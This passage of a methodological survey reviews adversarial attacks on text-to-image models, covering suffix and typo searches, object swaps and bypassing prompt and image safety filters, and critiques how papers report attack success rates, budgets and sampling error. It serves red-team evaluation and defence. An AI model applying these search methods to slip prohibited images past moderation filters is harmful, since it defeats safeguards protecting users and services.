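where the cosine compares the prompts' joined text vectors. Both weights are 1, so moving towards the target counts as much as moving away from the input. Setting w₁ to 0 turns the replacement attack into a removal attack. Anyone who reimplements the score should follow the paper's appendix, because the main text swaps the labels of the two sentences.

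Zhuang and colleagues also used only text vectors. To remove "a young man" from an image, they compared ten sentences with and without that phrase and kept the vector coordinates that shifted in the same direction in all ten pairs. They then searched for edits to the prompt that would change its vector in those coordinates.

Zhang, Wang and Liu describe the target object with ten generated reference images instead of a sentence. They then look for a prompt whose CLIP vector is, on average, most similar to the vectors of those images.

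Scoring a candidate on any of these objectives doesn't require a new image, so the search takes little compute, but a prompt can score well and still not produce the object. With five-token suffixes, Zhang, Wang and Liu's attack succeeded for 35.1% of prompts on their ten-image measure, which appears to require one matching image out of ten. Among the prompts that a CLIP text classifier assigned to the target category, it succeeded for 74.3%. The classifier can therefore have assigned at most 47% of the prompts (0.351 / 0.743) to that category. At least four-fifths of the failures came from prompts it had not assigned there, so the main obstacle was the search or the text encoder, not image generation.

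### One token or several per step

A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows roughly 3 × 10²³ five-token suffixes, far too many to try. Shahgir and colleagues use gradients to estimate which tokens would raise the score most at each position. At each step, they build 512 candidate prompts from those tokens and keep the one with the best score. A run of 100 steps produces 51,200 candidates without generating an image.

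They compared two versions of this search on HQ-Pairs. The first changes one token per candidate and succeeded in 24.4% of runs. The second can change several tokens per candidate and succeeded in 26.4%, a difference that may be due to chance. The second version starts by replacing all five tokens, then lowers the chance of replacement to 25% per token, so late candidates change 1.25 tokens on average.

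Shahgir and colleagues explain the second version's advantage by citing earlier evidence that CLIP encodes a sentence much like a bag of words, so order and grammar matter little. The gradient estimates the effect of each replacement as if the rest of the suffix stayed the same. If each word contributes about the same whatever surrounds it, the search can make several good replacements at once and their benefits add up. Changing one word at a time is safer when meaning depends on how the words relate, because two replacements that help separately may cancel out.

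The explanation is plausible, but CLIP is not a pure bag of words, since word order affected the images in a test by Du and colleagues. *VerifyPrompt* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the combined effect of two added tokens beyond their separate effects. Prompts with stronger interactions between tokens transferred less well to other models, whereas a pure bag of words would have no such interactions. The measure depends on the images, so the interactions could also arise during denoising. A direct test would shuffle the tokens of successful suffixes and check whether they still work.

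The settings suggest that any advantage may simply come from testing more distinct prompts with the same computation. The paper uses k for both the number of suffix tokens and the number of candidate tokens per position, and sets k to 5. If both numbers are five, the one-token search has only 5 × 5 = 25 different prompts to choose from at each step, so most of the 512 it tests are duplicates. A search that replaces all five tokens has 5⁵ = 3,125 to choose from.

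Zhuang and colleagues compared other search methods, each limited to five added characters. When the attack had no chosen object to remove, a greedy search lowered the CLIP score from 0.277 to 0.255, a gradient search to 0.226, and a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines the better candidates, to 0.203. But the search effort was not equal, since the genetic algorithm ran for 50 generations of 20 candidates while the gradient search took 100 steps. When there was a chosen object to remove, these two methods reached nearly the same score, at 0.186 and 0.189.

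Genetic algorithms did less well in *VerifyPrompt*, which uses altered prompts to check which model a service is running. Guo and colleagues report that their reinforcement-learning search needed fewer queries and gave better results than a greedy search, two genetic algorithms or a particle swarm. They point out that a prompt's score is partly random because the same prompt produces different images, and that genetic and greedy searches often struggle with this. The text-vector scores of Zhuang and colleagues don't have this noise, so a search method that works well on text scores may do badly on image scores.

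### Changing more tokens

Zhang, Wang and Liu tested their attack on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with suffixes of up to five tokens. The last column is the second rate divided by the third, as in the calculation above.

| Suffix tokens | Images showing the target | Success on the ten-image measure | The same, for prompts that reached the target category as text | Largest possible share of prompts that reached it |
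|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.3% | – | – |
| 1 | 1.6% | 4.8% | 60.0% | 8% |
| 2 | 5.6% | 14.6% | 57.0% | 26% |
| 3 | 11.0% | 24.4% | 73.2% | 33% |
| 4 | 14.9% | 30.3% | 70.3% | 43% |
| 5 | 17.9% | 35.1% | 74.3% | 47% |

Lengthening the suffix from one token to five makes success about seven times as common. Among prompts that reached the target category, the success rate rises only from 60% to 74%, so longer suffixes seem to help mainly by getting more prompts to that category. The third token adds the most to the share of images that show the target, and the fourth and fifth still add to it, but less. Zhang, Wang and Liu stopped at five tokens to keep the altered prompt similar to the original.

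These averages don't show the large differences between targets. In the object swaps, replacing the red panda took two tokens and replacing the guitar took all five, but Shahgir and colleagues give no other examples. An evaluator could record the shortest successful suffix for every pair, but would have to count the searches at each length as separate tries.

Zhang, Wang and Liu also replaced words inside the prompt while keeping the nouns. Replacing only prepositions produced the target in 2.4% of images, only adjectives and adverbs in 4.0%, and only verbs in 6.8%. Replacing all of these words together produced it in 25.7%, almost twice the sum of the three rates. They conclude that verbs play a pivotal role in a prompt, but the differences may also reflect how many words were replaced, because a prompt can contain more words of one class than another and some prompts have no adjectives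 or adverbs. A fair test would replace the same number of tokens in each class.

### Forbidden words and other limits

Shahgir and colleagues saw no loss of effectiveness when the search had to use synonyms or fragments of the target word, but they give no rates. In the study by Shahariar and colleagues, banning words lowered the attack success rate for nouns from 65% to 51%.

Zhang, Wang and Liu banned the ten words closest to the target in a separate model of word meanings and removed non-English tokens. Their search still found "pollo", Spanish for chicken, when the target was a cock, and part of a manufacturer's name when the target was a tractor. The difficulty of the task may therefore differ between two studies that both "ban the target word". Publishing the full list of banned tokens would let others repeat the comparison.

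Maus, Chao and colleagues (2023), in *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models*, define three levels of restriction for searches that can only submit prompts and see the resulting images. The first level allows any tokens, the second bans tokens related to the target, and the third also requires the search to put its tokens in front of a prompt that names a different object, much like an object swap. They allow 5,000 prompts at each of the first two levels and 10,000 at the third, because it is harder. The larger budget is reasonable for finding examples, but comparing the third level with the others then mixes the effect of the restriction with that of the doubled budget. Also reporting the third level's results at 5,000 prompts would separate the two effects.

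Limits on style can matter as much as forbidden words. Du and colleagues tested their limits on fluency and meaning separately and together, on long prompts:

| Limits | Success rate | Text similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 0.37 |
| Meaning only | 89.8% | 0.51 |
| Fluency only | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Both | 81.2% | 0.84 |

The fluency limit accounts for nearly all of the lost success. It also preserves more similarity than the meaning limit, which was designed to preserve it. One reason may be that the meaning limit uses a different language model from the CLIP encoder that measured the similarity in the table.

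### Typos, look-alike characters and sound-alike words

*Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks* (2023) imitates human mistakes by changing characters within words, using typos, lookalike characters and soundalike spellings. Any departure from the original prompt's content helps the attack, so its results belong with those of attacks that remove content rather than those that replace it.

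The search first deletes each word in turn and measures how much the images change. Starting with the most influential word, it then makes five random changes to each word and keeps the one with the best score. The study compares four objectives. One of them, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares the new images with those from the original prompt:

difference ≈ average similarity among new images − 2 · average similarity of new to original images + constant.

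The score is high when the new images resemble one another but not the originals. Another objective uses a t-test to compare how well the two sets of images fit the original prompt. The other two objectives approximate the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

The study tested Stable Diffusion on 50 prompts from ChatGPT and 50 photo captions, varying the share of changed words from 0% to 100%. On the ChatGPT prompts, image–text similarity fell as that share grew. For typos and look-alikes, with fewer than half the words changed, three of the four objectives lowered similarity more than twice as fast as random changes did. The fourth, one of the two divergence approximations, did about as badly as random changes. The search can raise this objective's score by exploiting errors in the CLIP text encoder used for scoring, without changing the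 images much.

On the photo captions, look-alike characters lowered similarity fastest and sound-alike spellings slowest. Random changes lowered it less than the attacks did, even when both altered every word. The choice of words doesn't matter when every word is changed, so the attacks' remaining advantage probably comes from keeping the best of five changes to each word. A random control that also keeps the best of five would show how much the choice of words adds.

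An image-based objective may also exploit weaknesses outside the text encoder. For typos in the ChatGPT prompts, image–text similarity fell by 0.21 points for each point of text similarity lost when the attack targeted only the encoder, and by 0.46 points when it targeted only the diffusion process. This comparison doesn't fully separate the two stages, because the diffusion objective rewards text that stays close to the original, which partly explains the larger drop.

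In a second experiment, the search stopped once its score passed a threshold. For typos in ChatGPT prompts, the t-test objective used 2.9 character edits and 19.4 queries on average and lowered the CLIP score from 27.6 to 23.2. The maximum mean discrepancy objective used 1.8 edits and 14.2 queries and lowered the score to 24.5. Success rates judged by human raters were nearly identical, at 84.3% and 84.2%. As the paper notes, its two sets of results are not directly comparable because the stopping rules differ. Comparing both objectives after the same number of edits and queries would avoid this problem.

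The human success rates also exclude prompts whose altered version produced clearly better-matching images. Those are failed attacks, so excluding them from the denominator raises the rates.

### What a stricter goal does to the rate

When Zhang, Wang and Liu tested the removal attack of Du and colleagues, it rarely produced a named object, which is unsurprising because it was built for a different goal. But RIATIG, a genetic algorithm designed to produce specific images, reached only 0.8% with suffixes and 1.3% with word substitutions in the same test, so a mismatched goal isn't the only reason for the low rates. RIATIG learns from queries, however, so its success rate could depend heavily on how many it is allowed.

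Zhang, Wang and Liu then tried to change the image's style, for example to a watercolour, while keeping the original object. They added a term to the objective to preserve the object's features in the text vector, and tested the attack with and without the term.

| Attack | Images in the target style | Images that keep the object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 93.2% |
| Suffix, with the extra term | 10.5% | 87.8% |
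| Suffix, without it | 39.3% | 71.4% |
| Word substitution, with the extra term | 10.6% | 85.7% |
| Word substitution, without it | 30.1% | 68.4% |

Adding a term to keep the object cuts the suffix attack's success rate by almost three-quarters, from 39.3% to 10.5%. That rate counts only the style, although the stated goal is to achieve both the style and the object. Without the term, 71.4% of images kept the object, so if both rates cover the same images, at least 39.3 + 71.4 − 100 = 10.7% met both parts of the goal. With the term, at most 10.5% did. The attack without the term was therefore at least as good at the full task, and probably much better. If style and object were independent, about 28% of images would meet both parts without the term and about 9% with it. The success rate for a two-part goal should count only images that meet both parts.

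### Counting the budget

The studies differ enormously in what they spend to find one altered prompt:

| Attack | Work per search | Images generated to find the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Shahgir and colleagues, object swap | 51,200 candidates scored as text | None |
| Zhuang and colleagues, genetic algorithm | 50 generations of 20 candidates, scored as text | None |
| Du and colleagues, removal | 100 search steps, then 100 candidate prompts | 200 |
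| Character changes with the t-test objective | 15 to 21 queries on average | About 220 to 320, at 15 images per query |
| Maus and colleagues, object generation | Up to 5,000 or 10,000 prompts | Up to 25,000 or 50,000, at five images per prompt |

No single unit measures all of these budgets. The object-swap search makes no queries to the image generator, but it requires access to the text encoder. Each step of Du and colleagues' method takes more compute than an ordinary query because it also computes gradients through the image generator.

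Papers can also understate the budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks* subtracts the number of words in the prompt from its query count and calls the rest the "true query times". For typos in ChatGPT prompts, this reduces the count from 19.4 queries to about nine. The subtracted queries find the influential words, and an attacker would have to make them too.

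More search does not always give a higher measured success rate. Du and colleagues report 68.7% success after 50 steps, 81.2% after 100 and 67.2% after 150. The drop shows that this search can get worse if it runs too long and nobody keeps the best earlier result. It doesn't show that a larger budget makes an attacker weaker, because an attacker with 150 steps could have saved the result from step 100.

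The useful amount of search also depends on the prompts. *PROMPTMINER* (2025) plots its results against the number of queries, though its task is a different one, recovering the prompt behind an image. The first phase of its search gained little after about 100 queries on simple captions, but a larger first-phase budget still led to better final results on Lexica prompts, which combine subjects with many style words. A comparison at 100 queries could therefore be fair on simple captions but stop too early on Lexica prompts.

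*Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* gives every method the same 20 rounds of refinement. This helps equalize their budgets, but the budgets are equal only if every method uses the same number of queries and images per round.

### Running a fair comparison

Two algorithms should be compared with the same goals, judge, number of tokens to change, and permitted vocabulary. The evaluator should set a common limit on queries and images, and report text-encoder evaluations and computing time separately. These limits should cover everything the attack needs, such as reference images, queries that rank words, and restarts. A method's budget should also include any extra tuning on the test prompts.

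A random control needs as many tries as the attack. Zhuang and colleagues compare a genetic algorithm that scores many candidates with random five-character strings, so the difference includes the benefit of choosing among candidates. If the scores of random strings followed a normal distribution, choosing the best of 1,000 would by itself give a score about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. A better control draws as many random strings as the attack evaluates, scores them with the same objective and keeps the best. Any remaining advantage then comes from how the algorithm searches.

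An evaluator can plot success against budget by running each search once to the largest budget and saving its best prompt so far after, say, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 queries. The evaluator should pick the best prompt by the search's own score, because picking it by the final judge's verdicts would turn the result into an any-of-K rate. The evaluator then generates the same number of new images from each saved prompt, because the images from the search may have scored well by luck.

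Suppose one algorithm succeeds on 20% of goals after 100 queries and 25% after 1,000, while another goes from 5% to 45%. The first is the greater risk on a service that blocks accounts after 100 suspicious requests, but the second is the greater risk on a model that attackers can run on their own computers. A search that scores only text needs a second curve showing success rate against computing time, because it may not query the image generator until it finishes.

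## Measuring systems that have safety filters

Image services often put filters around the model. A prompt checker reads the request before generation, and an image checker inspects the picture afterwards. Under the formal definition that Jin and colleagues use, an attack on such a system succeeds only if the altered prompt passes the prompt checker, the model draws something prohibited, the image passes the image checker, and the image matches the original request. The success rate is then a product of four shares:

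ASR = P(prompt passes) · P(image is prohibited) · P(image passes) · P(image matches).

Each share covers only the cases that got through the earlier steps. For example, the third is the share of prohibited images that the image checker misses, which is usually much lower than the share of all images it lets through.

### One attack, six success rates

Papers differ in which safety filters, if any, an attack must pass to count as successful. *Mind the Gap* (2026) counts an attack as successful if the prompt passes a prompt filter and the generator produces an unsafe image. Its definition does not include an image filter, and it reports success rates for one image and for any of four. *MacPrompt* (2026) requires at least one harmful image in N attempts. It reports these success rates for Stable Diffusion and nine methods of removing concepts from it, and separately reports how often prompts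 evade three text filters.

Suppose an attacker submits 1,000 altered prompts and gets at most one image for each. The prompt checker lets 600 through, and each of these produces an image. Of the 600 images, 240 are prohibited and 360 are harmless. The image checker lets through 100 of the prohibited images and 350 of the harmless ones. Of those 100 prohibited images, 40 show what the attacker originally wanted. Without a prompt checker, the 400 blocked prompts would have produced another 300 prohibited images.

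| What counts | Who uses this rule | Rate in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt passes the prompt checker | *MacPrompt*, as bypass rate | 60% |
| The image is prohibited, with no filter | *MacPrompt*, as ASR | 54% |
| The prompt and the image both pass | Jin and colleagues, as bypass rate | 45% |
| The prompt passes and the image is prohibited | *Mind the Gap*, as ASR | 24% |
| Both pass and the image is prohibited | Jin and colleagues, as reported ASR | 10% |
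| Both pass and the image is prohibited and matches | Jin and colleagues, in their formal definition | 4% |

Three papers could report ASRs of 54%, 24% and 10% for the same attack if they calculate the rate differently, and a reader could easily mistake these for three attacks of different strength. Converting one rate into another requires the counts at each step. The bypass rate is the easiest to misread, because an attacker can raise it by requesting milder content.

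### Five attacks on seven models

Jin and colleagues ran five attacks on their 400 test prompts, 50 from each of eight categories of prohibited content. GPT-4o-mini served as the prompt checker, Multihead Detector as the image checker, and GPT-4o as the judge. Three of the attacks are black-box and two are white-box. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Attack | Bypass rate | ASR | ASR confirmed by people | Images that match the request | ASR × match |
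|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box A | 7.00% | 7.00% | 6.75% | 30% | 2.1% |
| Black-box B | 51.75% | 5.75% | 5.50% | 37% | 2.1% |
| Black-box C | 57.00% | 8.25% | 8.00% | 30% | 2.5% |
| White-box A | 4.75% | 4.75% | 4.75% | 58% | 2.8% |
| White-box B | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0% | 35% | 0.2% |

Black-box B gets more than seven times as many prompts past the filters as black-box A but succeeds less often overall. About 11% of B's passing prompts count as successes (5.75 / 51.75), compared with all of A's. Ranking the attacks by bypass rate would put B far ahead.

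The last column estimates the ASR under the formal definition, which requires the image to match the original request. The formula for the reported ASR, in Jin and colleagues' supplement, omits this requirement. For black-box A, 7.00% × 30% is about 2%. This assumes that successful images match the request as often as all the images used to compute the match score. The assumption is weakest for black-box B and C, because most of their passing prompts gave harmless images, and a harmful image is probably more likely to match a harmful request. Their true rates could therefore be well above 2%. Still, white-box A rises from fourth place to first in this estimate, so omitting the match requirement could change the ranking.

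The match scores also suggest that the test used several images per prompt. The printed formula defines them as shares of all altered prompts, but some scores can't be shares of 400 prompts. For example, 46.67% of 400 is not a whole number. All 14 scores for the two white-box attacks fit exactly if each passing prompt produced ten images. If one harmful image in ten was enough for a success, the reported ASR is an any-of-ten rate.

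That would help explain why the ASR equals the bypass rate on all seven models for black-box A and both white-box attacks, which is suspicious. Black-box A had 216 passing prompts in total, and the judge, GPT-4o, found harmful content for every one. GPT-4o missed about 14% of unsafe images in its own test, so with one image per prompt it should have missed about 29 of the 216, even if all were harmful.

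| Model | Black-box A | Black-box B | Black-box C | White-box A | White-box B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 7.00% | 5.75% | 8.25% | 4.75% | 0.50% |
| Stable Diffusion XL 0.9 | 6.75% | 3.50% | 4.75% | 5.00% | 0.75% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 8.00% | 4.25% | 6.00% | 5.25% | 0.50% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 7.50% | 6.00% | 7.50% | 4.75% | 0.50% |
| HunyuanDiT 1.2 Distilled | 8.25% | 1.75% | 7.00% | 4.25% | 0.75% |
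| CogView3-Plus | 8.25% | 3.25% | 6.50% | 5.00% | 0.75% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 8.25% | 3.25% | 4.75% | 4.25% | 0.75% |

No ASR in the table is above 8.25%, and many of the gaps between models amount to a few prompts. The bypass rates vary even less. For black-box B, they range from 49.75% to 52.25%, as expected, because the prompt checker has no information about which model will draw the image. Stable Diffusion XL has a lower bypass rate than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo for four of the five attacks, so the table doesn't support Jin and colleagues' claim that the two oldest models are more vulnerable because they have higher bypass rates.

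The human check can only lower the success rate, because it covered only images that the judge had already labeled harmful. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, 184 prompts from black-box B passed both filters without counting as successes. If 5% of them had in fact produced harmful images, the ASR would be about 8% instead of 5.75%.

The attack table also has no row for the unaltered prompts, and this may be its most serious gap. In a separate test of prompt checkers, GPT-4o-mini caught on average 83% of plain harmful prompts in the same eight categories, so about 17% would pass without any attack. Multihead Detector misses about 46% of unsafe images. If half the passing prompts produced a prohibited image, direct requests would succeed for about

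0.17 × 0.5 × 0.46 = 4%

of the goals, and for about 8% if all of them did. That is the same range as the attacks. The estimate is rough, because GPT-4o-mini worked from a different instruction in the attack test and the prompts it misses are probably milder than average. But it is quite possible that some of these attacks did no better than asking directly.

### Weak and strong filters

The test of prompt checkers used 10,000 harmless prompts from real users, 3,750 harmful ones and 2,000 adversarial ones. The last column below covers a fixed set of adversarial prompts from an existing attack.

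| Prompt checker | Harmful and adversarial prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked | Fixed adversarial set: prompts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matcher | 15.6% | 1.6% | 86.8% |
| Azure Text Moderation | 32.4% | 0.2% | 37.0% |
| OpenAI Omni-Moderation | 43.8% | 0.1% | 29.3% |
| DistilBERT classifier | 63.5% | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| Google Text Moderation | 75.9% | 9.6% | 16.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini with examples | 76.6% | 6.7% | 2.9% |
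| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% | 13.8% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o with examples | 86.7% | 28.7% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 54.8% | 0.9% |

The same adversarial prompts get past the keyword matcher 87% of the time but past GPT-4o-mini only 1.5% of the time. A paper that tested only the keyword matcher could report a very strong attack. The prompts that pass a weak filter may be exactly the ones a stronger filter catches, so the pass rate on a weak filter gives almost no information about the pass rate on a stronger one.

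A weak filter also lets most unaltered harmful prompts through. Averaged over the eight categories in the attack test, Azure Text Moderation would pass about 80% of them and GPT-4o about 9%. An attack with a 75% bypass rate against Azure would therefore do worse than sending the prompts unaltered, while a 30% bypass rate against GPT-4o would more than triple the share that passes.

An ASR on a filtered system needs to be reported with the share of harmless requests blocked, because a developer could reduce any ASR to zero by blocking everything. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4o blocks 7 percentage points more of the harmful and adversarial prompts, but also 41 points more of the harmless ones. At these rates, if a service received 100,000 requests, of which 1,000 were harmful, GPT-4o would stop about 70 more harmful requests and about 40,000 more harmless ones.

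Filters also differ in quality. GPT-4o-mini, when given examples, blocks slightly more harmful prompts than Google's filter and fewer harmless ones. The ASR alone doesn't show whether a defence is better or merely stricter, because it doesn't measure how many harmless prompts are blocked.

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whole systems, without any attack, on 1,800 harmless prompts that sound risky and 1,785 harmful ones. An outcome counted as safe if the system refused or if at least two of three vision-language models judged the image harmless.

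| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Harmful prompts with a safe outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL·E 3, API | 18.5% | 57.2% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| DALL·E 3, ChatGPT website | 51.7% | 76.3% | 82.5% |

DALL·E 3 refuses nearly three times as many of the harmless prompts on the website as through the API. Cheng and colleagues suspect that both use the same filters, with stricter policies on the website. "An attack on DALL·E 3" could therefore mean either system, and the same attack could have very different success rates on the two. FLUX1.1 Pro has an adjustable tolerance for risky content, which Cheng and colleagues set to its lowest level, so a test on that model should state the setting.

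Cheng and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.898 between safety and the refusal of harmless prompts. The five averages in the table give a correlation of only 0.70, so the reported figure presumably uses results by category. The API version of DALL·E 3 was safer than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro and also refused fewer harmless prompts, which again shows that more refusals don't always make a system safer. On prompts about illegal activities, FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5% of the harmless ones but only 58.4% of the harmful ones.

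These refusal rates are much higher than ordinary users would see, because Cheng and colleagues kept prompts that another model, Chameleon-7B, often refused, to find borderline cases. To estimate how often users would be refused, an evaluator needs a sample of everyday requests, like the 10,000 that Jin and colleagues used.

### System-level tests from 2026

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives counts for most of the steps. OpenAI generated images from prompts designed to violate its policies, and an automated grader judged each image by the consensus of ten verdicts. OpenAI then checked whether the prompt filter and the image filter would each have caught the prohibited images. The thinking mode adds a reasoning step before the system generates the image.

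| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Prohibited images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Prohibited images caught by the image filter | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Prohibited images caught by the prompt filter | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Prohibited images missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Missed images as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

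The two modes have almost the same final success rates, 0.8% and 0.9%, but for different reasons. In standard mode, the model generates many prohibited images and the filters catch nearly all of them. In thinking mode, it generates far fewer, but the filters miss a larger share. OpenAI says it trained the thinking model to turn requests for prohibited images into safe ones. An evaluator who saw only the final rates couldn't tell where either system is weak.

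Multiplying the filters' separate error rates can underestimate how many prohibited images both miss. In standard mode, the image filter misses 12.7% of the prohibited images and the prompt filter misses 22.8%. If their errors were independent, both would miss 2.9%, or about 20 images, but they missed 27. Images that one filter misses seem somewhat more likely to be missed by the other.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* divides outcomes into safe images, blocked requests and unsafe images shown to the user. For the more precise of its two new models, these shares are 77.0%, 21.9% and 1.09%. In the same test, Images 2.0 showed an unsafe image for 1.64% of prompts, nearly twice the 0.87% in its own system card. OpenAI reported both figures for the same model, so something else in the test must have changed, such as the prompts or the filter settings.

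The results by category are more informative than the overall rate. For sexual content, the new model produced a safe image for only 10.4% of prompts, but the filters blocked nearly all the unsafe images, and only 0.52% of prompts led to one being shown. For wrongdoing, the model produced a safe image for 86.9% of prompts, and 2.86% led to an unsafe image being shown. The filters therefore missed about 22% of the unsafe images for wrongdoing and under 1% for sexual content. These percentages are consistent with 7 misses among 32 unsafe images for wrongdoing and 1 among 173 for sexual content, so the 22% is imprecise, but the filters look clearly weaker on wrongdoing.

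Neither card gives the share of harmless requests that the filters block, so readers can't tell whether a fall from 1.64% to 1.09% reflects a better system or a stricter one. OpenAI tracked both policy violations and excessive refusals for an earlier image generator, covered in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). The figures are also a version behind, since PCQuest's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 tackles a major frustration with AI image editing* dates the release of Images 2.6 to 4 November 2026.

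Other developers' systems also handle prohibited requests differently. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* gives safe rates on T2ISafety of 52% for Google's Nano Banana Pro and 40% for ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. Nano Banana Pro tends to alter the request and draw something milder, while Seedream 4.5 tends to either block the request or produce a highly toxic image. A system that quietly makes requests milder can have a high bypass rate and a low ASR, like black-box B in Jin and colleagues' test.

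All of these rates depend on what the filter and the judge classify as harmful. *CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son et al., 2026) contains prompts for scenes that look ordinary in most places but are offensive in one region. A language model rated their harm 0.82 points lower on a ten-point scale when given no cultural instructions than when told to judge as an expert on that region. Deployed moderation tools had similar blind spots. If the filter and the judge both miss such an image, it reaches the user and the evaluation records a failed attack.

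An evaluator who controls the whole system can collect every count by setting the filters to record their decisions without blocking anything. The model then generates an image for every prompt, and the judge assesses them all, including those the filters would have blocked. Running ordinary harmless requests through the same filters at the same settings shows how often they flag harmless requests. On a hosted service, the evaluator usually sees only a refusal or an image, but can still report the share of prompts in each set that were refused, that produced a harmless image, and that produced a prohibited one.

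## Sampling error, separating the factors and comparing published rates

Every success rate comes from a sample of prompts, attack runs and images, and a new sample would give a somewhat different rate. We can't estimate this sampling error from the number of images alone, because images from the same prompt share its difficulty.

Suppose an evaluator generates 100 images from each of ten prompts. Five prompts nearly always succeed and five nearly always fail, so the attack success rate is about 50%. Another ten prompts could easily include three or seven that nearly always succeed, which would make the rate about 30% or 70%. Generating 1,000 images per prompt would not reduce this uncertainty. Images generated with fresh seeds are independent evidence about their own prompt, but not about prompts in general.

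Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ

effective sample size = n / design effect.

Here n is the total number of images, m is the number per prompt, and ρ is the intra-cluster correlation, the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between prompts. With 100 images per prompt and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 50.5, so 1,000 images carry about as much information as 20 independent ones. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect, which is about 7 here.

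Shahgir and colleagues' object swaps have the same structure, with ten suffixes for each of 100 directions. Differences between four groups, defined by BSR and baseline distance difference, explain about 23% of the variation in outcomes. Using this share as ρ gives a design effect of about 3, which raises the standard error of the 26.4% average from 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points. The true ρ is probably higher, because directions also differ within each group.

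Errors of this size are common in other evaluations. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing language models, cites *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the finding that standard errors can more than triple once they account for repeated sampling of the same item. The UK's AI Security Institute describes grouping repetitions within questions, questions within subdomains, and subdomains within domains. An attack study has images grouped within suffixes, suffixes within directions, and directions within pairs of sentences.

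### Three results and their margins of error

None of ten suffixes turned the swan into a horse. If the true success rate for this swap were p, ten failures in a row would have a probability of (1 − p)¹⁰. This falls to 5% at

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26,

so the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. This is a one-sided 95% limit, and a two-sided interval would extend to 31%. For the reverse swap, which succeeded nine times out of ten, the two-sided interval runs from about 55% to 99.7%. The two intervals don't overlap, so the asymmetry is well established for this pair, although neither rate is precise.

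The textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails here. At 0 of 10 the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval would have zero width, implying that the swap certainly never works. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies such intervals for large samples, but *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against them with fewer than a few hundred data points. The paper also reports that they fail in simulations with grouped questions.

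A second example is the comparison of two search algorithms by Shahgir and colleagues, which succeeded in 26.4% and 24.4% of 1,000 attacks each. If all the attacks were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.264 · 0.736 / 1,000 + 0.244 · 0.756 / 1,000) ≈ 0.019.

The difference of 0.020 is about one standard error. The measured success rates of two equally good algorithms would differ by at least this much about 30% of the time. Detecting a true difference of two percentage points with 80% probability would take roughly 7,400 independent attacks per algorithm.

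Both algorithms attacked the same 100 directions, so a paired analysis would be better. For each direction, the evaluator subtracts one algorithm's success rate from the other's, then calculates the standard error from the 100 differences. A direction that is hard for both algorithms no longer adds noise. If both have the same chance of success on every direction and ρ is 0.23, the standard error falls to about 1.7 points, which still leaves the result unclear. The two-point difference would pass the usual 5% threshold only if nearly three-quarters of the variation came from differences between directions. The results for each direction would show whether it passes, but the paper gives only the averages.

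The third example compares two models. In tests by Jin and colleagues, black-box attack B succeeded on 23 of 400 prompts (5.75%) with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and on 14 of 400 (3.50%) with Stable Diffusion XL. If the samples are treated as independent, the difference of 2.25 points has a standard error of 1.5 points and a 95% interval of about −0.7 to 5.2 points, so these totals do not show that either model is more vulnerable. An unpaired test would need about 1,400 prompts per model to detect a true difference of this size with 80% probability.

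The two models faced the same 400 goals, so pairing could change the conclusion. McNemar's test ignores goals on which both models gave the same outcome. Among the rest, it checks whether one model accounts for more successes than an even split would produce by chance. The published totals don't show how many goals succeeded on both models, and the answer depends on that number:

| Goals that succeeded on both | Only on Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Only on Stable Diffusion XL | Chance of a split at least this uneven |
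|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 14 | 19% |
| 7 | 16 | 7 | 9% |
| 10 | 13 | 4 | 5% |
| 14 | 9 | 0 | 0.4% |

The same totals could therefore be weak or fairly strong evidence. The difference is statistically significant at the 5% level only if at least ten of the 14 goals that succeeded on Stable Diffusion XL also succeeded on version 1.5.

The more models a paper compares, the more likely it is that a large gap between two of them will appear by chance. Seven models give 21 pairwise comparisons for each attack, or 105 for five attacks. The largest gap for black-box B is between Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with 24 successes, and HunyuanDiT, with seven. If two models were equally vulnerable, the probability of a gap this large between them would be about 0.3%, but the probability of finding one somewhere among 21 comparisons could be around 6%. An evaluator can avoid this problem by naming the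 comparisons of interest before the test or by correcting for the number of comparisons afterwards.

### What few or no successes can show

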